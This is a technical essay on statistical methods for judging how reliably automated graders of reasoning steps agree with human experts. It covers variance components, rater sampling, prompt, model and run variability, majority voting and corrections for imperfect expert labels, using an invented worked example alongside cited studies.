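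The hit rate has the same problem. The grader catches 60% of wrong steps. In traces with three wrong steps, it would reject at least one of them 94% of the time if its misses were independent, but only 60% of the time if it always caught all three or none. Finding the first error is harder because the grader also has to pass every correct step before it. If the first error is at step 6 and the grader's mistakes are independent, it passes the first five steps and rejects the sixth 0.956⁵ × 0.60 = 48% of the time.

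Researchers who want to make a claim about traces can avoid these assumptions by scoring traces directly. This needs no new labelling, because the step labels already show whether each rater found any error in a trace and where the first one was.

### Estimating the components

The oldest method uses mean squares, which measure how much averages vary at each level. In the invented study, each trace has ten steps and each question has two traces. The expected mean squares for the three interactions are

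Rater by step: σ²(SR) = 0.030

Rater by trace: σ²(SR) + 10σ²(TR) = 0.100

Rater by question: σ²(SR) + 10σ²(TR) + 20σ²(QR) = 0.160

Researchers calculate the mean squares from the labels and solve for the variance components. For example, the rater-by-trace component is (0.100 − 0.030) / 10 = 0.007. The calculation is easy when every trace has the same number of steps, but the number varies in real traces.

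Restricted maximum likelihood works better when traces are unequal or labels are missing. It finds the variance components that make the observed labels most probable, after allowing for the overall mean also being an estimate. NCME demonstrates the method in free software with 36 people's answers to 30 right-or-wrong items.

Bayesian methods start with a range of plausible values for each variance component and use the data to narrow it down. The computer draws thousands of plausible sets of components and calculates the reliability coefficients for each, so the spread of the results gives an interval directly. Ten Hove and colleagues prefer this approach. In their study of drawings, the estimated rater variance was 0.24, with an interval from 0.12 to 1.16. Intervals this wide are typical when there are few raters, which was the main cause of poor estimates in their simulations.

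Variance estimates calculated from mean squares can also be negative. In the invented study, the expert and the grader mark the same number of steps as wrong, so the mean square for raters is 0. The estimated rater variance is then (0 − 0.160) / 2,000 = −0.00008. Since a variance can't be negative, analysts usually replace such an estimate with zero.

Replacing a negative estimate with zero is harmless when the estimate is negative by chance, but a clearly negative value can mean that the model doesn't fit the labelling scheme, and replacing it would hide that. For example, if raters mark only the first error in each trace as wrong and every other step as right, no trace can have two wrong steps. Steps in the same trace are then less alike than steps from different traces, so the trace component tends to come out negative.

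No method can separate effects that always occur together in the data. A rater-by-trace effect is a rater's tendency to judge a whole trace too strictly or too leniently, so it can be detected only when the same rater labels several steps of that trace. If the rater labels only one step, the effect can't be distinguished from disagreement about that step. With one trace per question, as in MedPRMBench, differences between questions can't be separated from differences between traces. If each rater labels each step only once, a stable difference of opinion looks the same as a slip.

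NCME's course calls this the "problem of one". It is most serious when the data come from a single rater. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) examines the use of KR-20, a standard reliability coefficient for right-or-wrong test items, to evaluate a language model that scores answers. In one case, KR-20 was 0.52, but an error-free scorer would have produced the same value. With one judge and one prompt, there is no variation between scorers, so the coefficient mostly reflects the set of answers.

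A study with one expert and one grader avoids this extreme, but it can't show which of the two causes the rater-related components. The rater-by-trace component of 0.007, for example, could arise because either the grader or the expert marks down certain writing styles.

### Right-or-wrong labels on a logistic scale

The model so far treats 0 and 1 as ordinary numbers. That is enough for dividing up the variance, because the components depend only on covariances between labels. However, the effects for a particular step can add up to a probability below 0 or above 1. A logistic model avoids this by applying the same effects to the log-odds, where p is the probability that the rater calls the step wrong:

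log[p / (1 − p)] = μ + Q + T + S + R + QR + TR + SR

An effect of 1 on this scale raises a probability of 10% to 23%, and one of 50% to 73%.

Reliability also means something different on the log-odds scale. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI, explains that coefficients on this scale describe an ideal case in which researchers could observe the underlying tendencies directly. An actual label is more like the toss of a coin weighted to land heads with probability p, which adds a variance of p(1 − p). Coefficients for observed labels include this noise, so they are usually lower.

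The difference can be large. Suppose each rater forms an impression of how bad every step is, these impressions follow a normal distribution, and the rater labels the worst 10% of steps as wrong. The four counts in the invented study then imply a correlation of about 0.83 between the expert's impressions and the grader's, although kappa is 0.56. Both figures come from the same labels, so a grader with a reliability of 0.83 in one paper isn't necessarily better than a grader with 0.56 in another.

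Treating ordered labels as plain numbers gives a biased estimate of correlation on the underlying scale. *Estimating intracluster correlation for ordinal data* (2022) simulated data with a true correlation of 0.80 on that scale. Treating the categories as numbers underestimated it by 0.06 on average, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only 80% to 89% of the time. Models designed for ordered categories were almost unbiased, and their intervals contained the true value 92% to 95% of the time.

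The observed scale is more relevant for a grader whose verdicts people will act on, because users receive only the verdicts. The underlying scale is more useful when developers plan to use a grader's raw scores or move its threshold. Ten Hove and colleagues developed their method for continuous ratings. They say it can be extended to right-or-wrong labels through an underlying scale, but that researchers still have to test how well this works for multilevel data.

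### Mistakes that all raters share

All these methods can detect an error only when raters differ. If every rater makes the same mistake, the analysis attributes it to the step. Suppose that the expert and the grader both reject an unfamiliar but valid method, and that this adds 40 correct steps to the 120 that both call wrong. The number of disagreements stays at 160, so raw agreement is still 92%, but kappa rises from 0.56 to 0.62 because the shared mistakes increase the variance that counts as real differences between steps.

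Shared oversights have the opposite effect. If both raters had accepted 40 of the steps they now both call wrong, kappa would fall to 0.46. A reader could not tell from the labels whether the raters had missed errors or the questions were easier and led to fewer errors.

Adding raters who share a bias doesn't correct it. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that high agreement between judges doesn't rule out bias, because two judges can share the same one. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* points out that a G-study provides evidence only that scores generalize to other conditions, which is one part of the case for their validity.

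Experiments can expose some shared biases. Language models that compare two answers often favour whichever comes first, and the Stanford chapter recommends swapping the order to see whether the verdict changes. To test step graders in a similar way, one could rewrite a correct step in unfamiliar notation, or a wrong one in a more confident style, and have the graders judge it again. Since the mathematics is unchanged, a consistent change of verdict would reveal a bias even if every rater had it.

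## What two or three experts can show about experts in general

Most studies of step graders use two or three experts, but readers usually want to know about other experts too. A study can describe its own experts precisely and still provide little evidence about others.

### Naming the population of experts

Researchers can treat the raters as fixed, which limits their claims to those people but lets them make the result as precise as they want by labelling more steps. If they instead treat the raters as random, meaning a sample from a larger population, labelling more steps still leaves some uncertainty, which they can reduce only by adding raters.

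Medical researchers published the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS) in 2011. Item 4 of the *GRRAS checklist for reporting of studies of reliability and agreement* (2021) reads "Specify the rater population of interest (if applicable)". Gerke, Möller and colleagues (2018) write in *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)* that the choice of population determines how to analyse the data. If the raters are the only people who do the job in daily practice, they are fixed, and the study can estimate the differences between them directly. If the results should apply to other studies or hospitals, the raters are random, and the analysis needs a variance component for them, which takes more data to estimate well.

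For a study of mathematical reasoning, the population might be people with a doctorate in mathematics who have read the labelling guidelines. The word "experts" alone is too vague, because a professor and a first-year graduate student may differ in how many omitted details they accept.

Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark argue in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* that raters should seldom, if ever, count as fixed. They would treat even the judges of the US Supreme Court as random, since the court's membership changes. A repeat of a study would probably use different people, so recruiting whoever was available is not a good reason to call raters fixed, though some researchers give it.

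Their position is too strict for a company that only wants a grader to reproduce the verdicts of its two current reviewers. But a paper's claim that its grader "agrees with experts" is about experts in general. Recruiting whoever is available is a further problem, because the formulas for random raters assume random sampling. Two colleagues from one laboratory probably share habits, so the difference between them is likely to understate how much experts differ in general.

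### Gwet's variance for a sample of raters

Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, points out that the usual standard errors for agreement coefficients account only for the sampling of items. The cluster bootstrap has the same limitation because it resamples questions but keeps the same raters.

In his example, nine psychologists each sorted 40 images into five stages of physical development. Kappa for the whole group was 0.62, but it ranged from 0.59 to 0.72 depending on which seven of the nine he included. The usual 95% interval was 0.53–0.71. Also accounting for the sampling of psychologists widened it to 0.48–0.77, so the data no longer ruled out a kappa of 0.50.

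Gwet's estimator adds a term for raters to the usual term for items. If the populations of steps and experts are both large, it is

var(κ) ≈ S²/n + 4V/r

Here n is the number of steps and r the number of experts. S² measures how much individual steps differ in their contribution to kappa, and V measures how much the experts differ in their agreement with the panel. To find V, calculate the following for each expert, then take the average squared distance of these values from their mean:

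κ(expert) = [A − (1 − κ)E] / (1 − Pe)

A is the average share of the panel, including the expert, that gives the same label as the expert. E is the share expected by chance from the label frequencies, and Pe is the chance agreement for the whole panel. The factor of 4 appears because kappa averages over pairs of raters. Each expert is in 2/r of the pairs, so one unusual expert shifts the result twice as far as in a simple average, and squaring this doubled shift gives the 4.

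Suppose three experts label 1,000 steps. They all call 850 steps right and 50 wrong, and on each of the other 100, one expert disagrees with the other two. Expert C is the one who disagrees on 80 of these steps, and experts A and B on 10 each. A and B each call 100 steps wrong, and C calls 90 wrong. Fleiss' kappa is 0.62, S² is about 1.13 and V is about 0.005. The table shows the 95% margin of error for different numbers of steps with the same pattern of labels, ignoring clustering.

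| Steps | Margin for these three experts | Margin for experts of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.21 | ±0.26 |
| 1,000 | ±0.07 | ±0.17 |
| 10,000 | ±0.02 | ±0.16 |

Using 10,000 steps instead of 1,000 costs ten times as much and hardly reduces the margin in the last column. Reducing it much further would require more experts.

Adding items can make the usual confidence interval less likely to contain the population value, because the interval narrows around the value for the particular raters in the study. In Gwet's simulations with five raters, the usual 95% interval for kappa contained the population value 91.4% of the time with 20 items and 86.9% of the time with 50. The interval from his new formula contained it 94.2% of the time with 20 items and 91.4% with 50.

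He simulated only panels of five or more raters. For three experts the formula is probably too optimistic, because V divides by the number of raters, three, instead of by two, which makes it a third too small on average.

The formula fails with two raters. Every disagreement involves both of them, so A is the same for both. If they also mark the same number of steps as wrong, as the expert and the grader do in the invented study, V is zero. The formula then adds nothing to account for the sampling of raters, however much a third rater might have differed from these two.

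### How little two experts reveal about the rest

Two experts also give a very poor estimate of how much experts vary in strictness. Suppose one calls 10% of steps wrong and the other 14%, and each has labelled enough steps to make these figures exact. The estimated standard deviation between experts is 2.8 percentage points. If strictness is normally distributed among experts, the chi-square distribution gives a 95% interval for the true variance. The next table shows how the interval shrinks if larger panels produce the same estimate.

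| Experts | True variance, as a multiple of the estimate | True standard deviation, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 to 1,018 | 1.3 to 90 |
| 3 | 0.27 to 39 | 1.5 to 18 |
| 5 | 0.36 to 8.3 | 1.7 to 8.1 |
| 10 | 0.47 to 3.3 | 1.9 to 5.2 |

The upper limit for two experts is uninformative because it exceeds 50, the largest standard deviation that percentages between 0 and 100 can have. Near agreement between two experts is therefore weak evidence that experts in general nearly agree.

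The same problem affects a grader's average agreement with experts. If its kappa is 0.60 with one expert and 0.52 with another, the average is 0.56 with a standard error of 0.04. With only two experts, a 95% interval extends 12.7 standard errors on each side, so the interval for the average over all such experts runs from 0.05 to beyond 1, even before allowing for the sampling of questions. With five experts and the same average and spread, it would extend only 0.07 on each side.

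### Simulations with few raters

In the 2021 paper that proposed separate coefficients for each level of the data, ten Hove and colleagues tested how well their method works with few raters. They simulated ratings of subjects within clusters, which correspond to steps within traces. Each simulated dataset had 20 or 40 clusters, 10 or 30 subjects per cluster, and 2, 5 or 10 raters who rated every subject. They also varied how much clusters and raters differed, and ran each of the resulting 48 conditions 1,000 times.

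The number of raters affected bias much more than the number of clusters or subjects did. Coefficients for subjects were nearly unbiased, but those for clusters were often too low, in some conditions by more than 10%. This underestimation was worst with two raters and for absolute agreement, which counts differences in strictness as error. The estimated standard deviation between raters was up to 30% too low. The intervals performed better than the estimates and contained the true value at least 90% of the time, partly because they were too wide when there were few raters.

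Reliability estimates are worse for clusters because clusters usually differ less than subjects do, so an error in estimating rater variance has a larger effect. In the hardest conditions, the true variances were 1 for subjects, 0.16 for clusters, 0.16 for raters, 0.50 for rater by subject and 0.16 for rater by cluster. For a single rater, absolute agreement is then 1/1.66 = 0.60 for subjects and 0.16/0.48 = 0.33 for clusters. If a study overestimated the rater variance at 0.32, the coefficient would fall by 9% for subjects, to 0.55, and by 25% for clusters, to 0.25. For step graders, this means two experts can give a reasonable estimate of reliability within traces but a poor one between traces.

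### Rotating experts through the traces

To address this, Ten Hove and colleagues then tried drawing two or three raters for each subject at random from a pool of five or ten, which requires no extra labels per subject. They tested this under the conditions where the original design had done worst, with 20 clusters of 10 subjects and little variation between clusters or raters.

Bias fell noticeably, and the 95% intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. A pool of five raters worked about as well as a pool of ten, but using three raters per subject instead of two reduced the bias considerably. Coefficients of absolute agreement for clusters were still more than 10% too low.

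For reasoning traces, this design should assign experts to whole traces rather than single steps. An expert can't judge step 7 without reading the first six, so drawing new experts for every step would waste reading time. Suppose the invented study has enough expert time for two readings of each of its 200 traces. Two experts could read all 200, or five experts could read 80 each, with each of the ten possible pairs sharing 20 traces. The total work is the same, but the second option samples five experts instead of two.

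Assigning whole traces probably loses some of the simulated improvement. When each of ten subjects in a cluster gets its own two raters from a pool of five, nearly all five judge some part of the cluster, whereas only two experts see each trace when it is assigned whole. Giving the two traces on each question to different pairs of experts would at least let three or four experts judge most questions.

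Rotating experts can also distort a ranking of traces, since a trace may look bad only because it went to the two strictest experts. A formula in the guidelines by ten Hove and colleagues gives the size of this error when each trace's score is the average of two experts' scores. If the two are drawn at random from five, 30% of the variance in experts' strictness enters the error of the ranking. The share is 50% if every trace has its own pair and zero if the same pair reads every trace. A study that compares answers to the same question can avoid the problem by giving all of those answers to one pair.

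Researchers have some freedom in how they form the pairs. Jorgensen, van der Ark and ten Hove, in *Factors Affecting Efficiency of Interrater Reliability Estimates from Planned Missing Data Designs*, simulated studies with a fixed total of 384 ratings to plan an evaluation of a Dutch tool for assessing young suspects. Fixed teams and randomly overlapping teams gave almost equally precise results. Teams of two or four raters per subject were slightly better than teams of eight, because the same number of ratings could cover more subjects. But every design in the team-size comparison had at least 48 raters, so the comparison doesn't show that a small pool is enough.

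Alternatively, one expert can read every trace while the others split the second readings. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2025), in *How to Estimate Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Interrater Reliability*, found that this worked about as well as random assignment in the two hardest conditions of their simulations. This design assumes that all the experts come from the same population, which is doubtful if the one who reads everything is the senior author and the rest are students.

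Even with six raters, the variance between them can be very uncertain. The same paper analyses ratings of 29 student clinicians, each rated by two people from a pool of six. The estimated variance between raters was 1.09, with an interval from −0.55 to 2.73, so the data were compatible both with raters being equally strict and with a variance more than twice the estimate.

In *How to estimate ICCs for interrater reliability from incomplete designs*, ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark recommend maximum likelihood estimation for continuous ratings, with intervals computed by simulation. For right-or-wrong labels, they prefer a Bayesian method because it is more accurate, although it is slow.

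### Steps that are simply right or wrong

The claim that 17 × 24 = 408 is right whoever reads it, and a program can check it. If a calculator or proof checker supplies the reference label, the study measures the grader's accuracy instead of its agreement with people. It then doesn't need to generalize to a population of experts, and the only sampling that matters is of questions and traces.

When people supply the labels, a grader's score depends on which experts the researchers hired, even if every step has a definite answer. A perfect grader would lose points wherever the experts mislabeled a step. This matters most on hard problems, where the ProcessBench experts often disagreed.

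It also fails when the step needs interpretation before anyone can check it. A proof checker accepts only formal statements, so a person or program must first translate the written step. If the step skips part of the argument, the checker can confirm that a completed version is valid, but not that the original wording was complete enough.

In law and medicine, many reasoning steps have no correct answer independent of professional judgment. Calling a diagnostic inference reasonable largely means that competent physicians would accept it, so the label is partly a claim about physicians in general.

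If a study includes both steps that a program can check and steps that need judgment, researchers can use the program for the first kind and experts for the second. If the experts also label some of the checkable steps without seeing the program's results, the researchers can measure each expert's error rate directly. Those rates may not apply to steps that need judgment, but they show how much of the disagreement on checkable steps comes from mistakes.

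## How much a grader varies with its prompt, model and run

An automated grader's verdicts fill one column in the table of labels, as an expert's do, but they depend on the model version, prompt and verdict format the researchers chose. The researchers also probably ran the grader only once. Other reasonable choices would have changed some verdicts, and perhaps kappa too. Process reward models have fewer such settings and normally return the same score for the same input, so their verdicts depend mainly on the model version and the threshold.

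### Prompts, models and runs in the variance model

The variance model for raters can include these settings if each one has its own term. Let X be the score for step S from a grader that uses prompt wording W and model M:

X = μ + S + W + M + SW + SM + WM + SWM + E

W and M are differences in overall strictness, and SW and SM are effects on particular steps, such as when a model consistently misreads some notation. E is the variation between repeated runs, which occurs because language models choose their words partly at random.

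*How many prompts, models, and runs?* works through an example with simulated ratings of whole texts. Three models rate 120 requests written by language learners from 0 to 5. Each model rates every request five times with each of four prompt wordings, for a total of 7,200 ratings.

| Component | Variance | Shrinks when averaging over more |
|---|---|---|
| Text (real differences) | 1.089 | – |
| Prompt | 0.053 | prompts |
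| Model | 0.077 | models |
| Text by prompt | 0.052 | prompts |
| Text by model | 0.154 | models |
| Prompt by model | 0.009 | prompts or models |
| Text by prompt by model | 0.072 | prompts or models |
| Run, with other error | 0.108 | prompts, models or runs |

With one prompt, one model and one run, the variance components that can change the ranking of texts (the three interactions with text, plus run noise) add up to 0.386. The reliability coefficient for ranking is therefore 1.089 / (1.089 + 0.386) = 0.74. The coefficient for comparing scores with a fixed standard is 0.67.

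The grader would seem much more reliable to a researcher who only reran one combination of prompt and model. Krippendorff's alpha between runs is about 0.93, because the prompt and model affect each text the same way in every run, and alpha counts those effects as real differences between texts. The next table shows how the ranking coefficient changes with the design.

| Prompts × models × runs | Ratings per text | Reliability |
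|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 1 × 3 × 1 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 |

With one prompt and one model, even unlimited runs would raise the coefficient only to 0.80. But the tutorial's variances are illustrative, so studies of real graders are needed to estimate the size of each component.

### Measurements on real graders

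The main studies of how prompt, model and run affect grades tested graders on whole texts, such as essays, company transcripts and chatbot replies, rather than on reasoning steps. In most of them, the choice of model affected grades more than the prompt or the run did.

In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different companies score 1,946 earnings calls, in which managers answer analysts' questions. The models used identical prompts to score each call on 13 measures, including sentiment and political risk. On average, 34.4% of the variance in scores came from differences between calls that the models agreed on. Another 33.4% came from some models giving higher scores overall, and 32.2% came from models responding differently to particular calls, including any random variation between runs. The first share is the closest to real differences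 between calls, although it also includes any mistakes that all seven models shared.

That share was 74% for sentiment but only 4% for a measure with an explicit rule, which was to count the names, dates, amounts and other specific details and divide by the number of words. The models disagreed about what to count, and several gave word totals that were far off. Using the true totals raised the average correlation between models from 0.23 to 0.47. Different models may therefore apply even a precise definition of a wrong step differently.

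Averaging the scores from all seven models gave a mean reliability of 0.84 for ranking calls and 0.72 for the level of the scores. Boustanifar and Mansouri used inexpensive models in their main analysis. They found that newer, stronger models disagreed less, but still substantially.

Song, Lee and Jiao compared models with people in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*. Two human raters and seven models scored 60 stories and 60 email replies, written in Chinese by 30 students. With two raters and two tasks of each type, reliability was 0.81 for the humans and 0.71 for the models. The models differed less than the humans in overall strictness, but they agreed less about which students wrote better.

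For the email replies, averaging one human with two models was less reliable than averaging one human with one model, because the second model reduced the human's share of the average from a half to a third. Adding less reliable raters can therefore make an average worse. The study had only two human raters, and its models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so the gap between 0.81 and 0.71 may not apply to current graders.

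*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) had three models judge 141 chatbot replies in a safety test, using five prompts and eight runs. Differences in the judges' strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and their different responses to particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording alone and run noise each contributed less than 0.5%, but a further 12.4% came from prompts affecting the judges differently. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost of one judge and one prompt.

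Prompt effects can be much larger if the wordings aren't equivalent. In a separate test where models answered multiple-choice questions, Messing found that differences among four prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers were cut off. Including that prompt and counting the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance to 70%. For a step grader, leaving out how to treat steps after an error would be a similar mistake, because it sets a different task.

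Trivial edits to a grading prompt can affect grading on some criteria. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, added typing errors, line breaks and synonyms to grading prompts. They measured how much the spread in estimated quality among items with the same rating changed between versions. When GPT-4o rated summaries, this variation was 5% for relevance and 29% for coherence. They consider up to 10% acceptable.

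A grader's scores may also depend on the rating scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models and 12 people rate 150 items on three scales. The reliability coefficient between the average model score and the average human score was 0.85 on a scale of 0–5, 0.81 on 0–10 and 0.84 on 0–100. Chance may explain part of these small differences. In a larger set of items, each model's scores on the three scales agreed closely for toxicity (0.95 on average) but less well for the quality of chatbot answers (0.74). Random variation between runs probably contributed to the lower figure, since the models' settings allowed it.

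Run noise varies widely between tasks and models. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three models three times with identical settings. When the models judged whether a summary was consistent with its source, alpha between runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. When they compared chatbot conversations, alpha fell to 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56, and even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored answers to 29 questions 50 times, and 44.7% of the variance was run noise. By contrast, *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, found that the standard deviation between three judges was two to four times the standard deviation between ten runs of one judge.

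The variance model also applies to step graders, but these percentages may differ. Many steps have a definite answer, which should reduce disagreement between models. If a grader judges a whole trace in one run, a single chance misreading can affect many steps. Run noise then contributes to both the rater-by-trace and rater-by-step components, and measuring it requires rerunning the grader on whole traces.

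### Why ten runs are not ten raters

Ten runs of one model share its constant misreadings. In the tutorial's example, 0.278 of the error variance of 0.386 stays the same when the same prompt and model run again, so the errors in any two runs have a correlation of 0.72. By the design-effect formula, ten runs are then worth

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.72) = 1.3

independent raters. Different models also share errors, but less completely. In Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the average correlation between the errors of ten judges was 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges.

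Suppose that 120 of the 160 disagreements in the invented study recur every time the grader runs. The other 40 come from 200 borderline steps, where the grader contradicts the expert on each step in one run out of five. A majority vote over nine runs would remove about 36 of those 40 and raise agreement from 92% to 93.8%. More runs could not raise agreement above 94%, because the 120 constant disagreements would remain.

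A majority vote over three runs had a similarly modest effect in Haldar and Hockenmaier's study, raising the accuracy of judgments about summaries by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Turning off random sampling makes a model repeat its answer, but accuracy was then 0.2 to 0.7 points below that of the average single run. Those losses are no larger than the usual differences between runs, so they are weak evidence that turning off sampling reduces accuracy, but there was no sign that it helps.

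Voting has had mixed results for step graders. In *ScalePRM* (2025), combining repeated checks of each step matched the researchers' own labels on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check. *GenPRM* (2025) also improved its grader's performance on ProcessBench by voting, especially on harder problems. But when Pandit and colleagues combined verdicts from repeated runs of gpt-oss-20B, an OpenAI model, its score on Hard2Verify hardly changed. Letting the model reason for longer raised the score from about 60 to 71 out of 100. A likely explanation is that random variation between runs caused many of the errors in the first two studies, while the errors in the third mostly recurred from run to run.

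Taking a majority vote over several runs can make a grader less accurate. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tested three models that judged 92% to 98% of standard mathematical traces correctly. The same models wrongly rejected 76% to 85% of traces that contained valid but unfamiliar steps. If a grader has an 80% chance of rejecting such a trace in each run, a majority of three runs will reject it 90% of the time.

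High self-consistency is therefore not evidence that a grader agrees with experts. A grader that approves every step is perfectly consistent, even if experts would reject many of them. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a model marked passages in stories from five African communities. For the Hausa stories, the F1 score between its runs was 0.82, but its F1 score against human labels was 0.08 for exact passages and 0.20 with credit for partial overlap. Low self-consistency does limit agreement with experts, because two contradictory verdicts on a step can't both match the expert's.

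Changes in verdict can still help identify doubtful cases. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) had two models answer several equivalent versions of financial questions, a task closer to solving problems than to grading them. Their counts imply that about 6% of highly consistent answers were wrong, compared with 34% of the others. But highly consistent answers were so common that they still included 60% of all errors. If the same holds for grading, sending an expert only the steps whose verdicts change would miss most of the grader's mistakes.

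### What a result covers and when to measure again

A company that always uses the same model version, prompt and scale can treat them as fixed. The agreement result then applies to that configuration, used in the same way on similar traces. If the company will run the grader once per trace, it should measure agreement using single runs rather than a majority vote.

Researchers need to test several models to support a claim that language models in general can grade steps. Messing treats items, equivalent prompts and repeated runs as random samples, so they contribute less to the error as a study averages over more of them. The model, the scoring method and the temperature (which controls randomness) are deliberate choices. Adding items or runs under one choice doesn't reduce that choice's effect, so researchers have to average over several choices or report how much the result changes between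 them (its sensitivity).

Ignoring the choice of judge and prompt makes large studies look too precise. Messing used models as judges to pick the better of two chatbot replies, and calculated ordinary 95% confidence intervals from one judge and one prompt. With 2,000 comparisons, the intervals contained the average over all three judges and five prompts only 78% of the time. With 100 comparisons, they contained it more often because they were wider.

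Agreement with experts needs to be measured again after any change to the prompt, scale, threshold, number of votes or model version, even if the provider keeps the same product name. The tutorial recommends recording version identifiers and access dates, because providers can update models without notice. Measuring again usually takes little work, because researchers can run the new configuration on the steps that experts have already labelled and compare its results with the old ones.

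Reusing those labels to choose among many prompts tends to overstate how well the chosen prompt agrees with experts. If ten prompts are equally good but their measured kappas vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest measured kappa will be about 0.05 too high on average. Researchers need to measure the chosen prompt's agreement on labelled questions they didn't use to select it.

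New kinds of traces require new expert labels, even if the grader stays the same. A different subject or solver can introduce steps that the grader misgrades, and a change in the share of wrong steps also changes kappa. The solver's prompt may matter too. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a judge found errors in 19% to 26% of GPT-5.2's reasoning chains, depending on which of three prompts produced them. With only 50 scenarios per prompt, that range could be due to chance.

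## When a grader can stand in for an expert

Researchers often argue that a grader is good enough if it agrees with experts as much as the experts agree with one another. *DeepSurvey* (2026), which presents a system for writing literature surveys, replaces one member of a human panel with a language model. Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) is 0.640 for the mixed panel and 0.658 for the all-human panel, and the paper calls the model "a stable and credible component of the evaluation protocol".

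The argument depends on four premises, even if it seems unfair to ask a grader to match an expert more closely than other experts do. The figures for grader-expert agreement and expert-expert agreement have to be comparable. The experts have to agree with each other well enough for their agreement to be a useful standard. The study has to show that the grader isn't much worse than an expert, which takes more than failing to find a difference. Finally, the grader's mistakes have to do no more harm than an expert's.

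### Why the comparison favours the grader

Mistakes by either expert lower the agreement between them. Suppose two equally accurate experts make independent random errors and their verdicts correlate at 0.48. (For right-or-wrong labels, this correlation equals kappa if both experts reject the same share of steps.) This correlation is the product of each expert's correlation with the correct labels, so each correlates with the correct labels at √0.48 = 0.69. A perfect grader would therefore correlate with either expert at only 0.69, which is still far above the 0.48 between the experts.

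A grader that makes real errors can also exceed 0.48. If 10% of steps are wrong, a grader that catches 82% of them and rejects 2% of correct steps correlates with the correct labels at 0.80, and with an expert at 0.80 × 0.69 = 0.55. Experts of this quality catch only about 72% of wrong steps, so the grader is better than they are. But it still misses nearly one wrong step in five, and exceeding 0.48 doesn't show that this is good enough.

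The comparison becomes unfair when researchers score the grader against a pooled label but compare experts one to one. Pooling removes some individual error. If k experts correlate with one another at r, another expert of the same quality would correlate with their average at

r × √[k / (1 + (k − 1)r)]

If pairs of experts correlate at 0.48 on average, another expert would be expected to correlate at 0.59 with the average of three experts and at 0.67 with the average of sixteen. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) compares a judge's correlation with the average of 16 experts to the correlations between pairs of those experts. The judge's correlation was higher, but a seventeenth expert's probably would have been too.

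He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, measured this effect on ratings of software. In one dataset, nine students rated how readable 124 pieces of code were. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.28 between the model Mistral Large and the students' median, and 0.23 among the students. When He and colleagues compared each student with the median of the other eight, alpha was 0.40, higher than the model's 0.28, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. On all three software tasks they studied, the best judges from earlier papers scored below this fairer human baseline overall.

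Looking only at disputed items can also give a grader a misleading lead over human raters in measured agreement. On code summaries whose content all three raters scored differently, GPT-4-turbo's alpha with the median was 0.41 to 0.45, while alpha among the raters was about zero. As a control, He and colleagues put one human rater in the model's role and selected summaries on which the other two disagreed. The human's lead was 0.48 for Java code and 0.39 for Python, larger than GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries (0.26 and 0.30). Selecting items on which the comparison raters disagree favors any outside rater. Reporting disputed steps separately is otherwise good practice, but a study that does so needs this control before it compares the grader with people.

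The choice of reference can matter even more. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in 51%.

### Correcting for unreliable experts

The standard correction estimates how well the grader would correlate with error-free labels:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the reference)

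A single expert's reliability is the correlation between experts, r. For the average of k experts, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), which is 0.73 for three experts with r = 0.48. A grader that correlates with their average at 0.69 would have a corrected correlation of about 0.80.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a version for right-or-wrong labels that uses the expert's own error rates. In the invented study, the expert and the grader both reject 6% of steps, and the grader alone rejects 4%. Suppose that the expert catches 90% of wrong steps and rejects 1% of correct ones, rates that researchers might learn from steps a program can check. Let A be the share of all steps that are wrong and that the grader rejects, and B the share that are correct and that it rejects. Then

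0.90A + 0.01B = 0.06

0.10A + 0.99B = 0.04

The solution is A = 0.066 and B = 0.034. By the same reasoning, 10.1% of steps are truly wrong, so the grader's hit rate is 66% instead of 60%.

This correction assumes that the grader's errors are independent of the expert's once we know whether the step is correct. This is doubtful because a difficult step can mislead both. If the grader missed every wrong step that the expert missed, it caught at most 120 of about 202 wrong steps, or 59%. In that case, the correction would have raised the hit rate when it should have lowered it.

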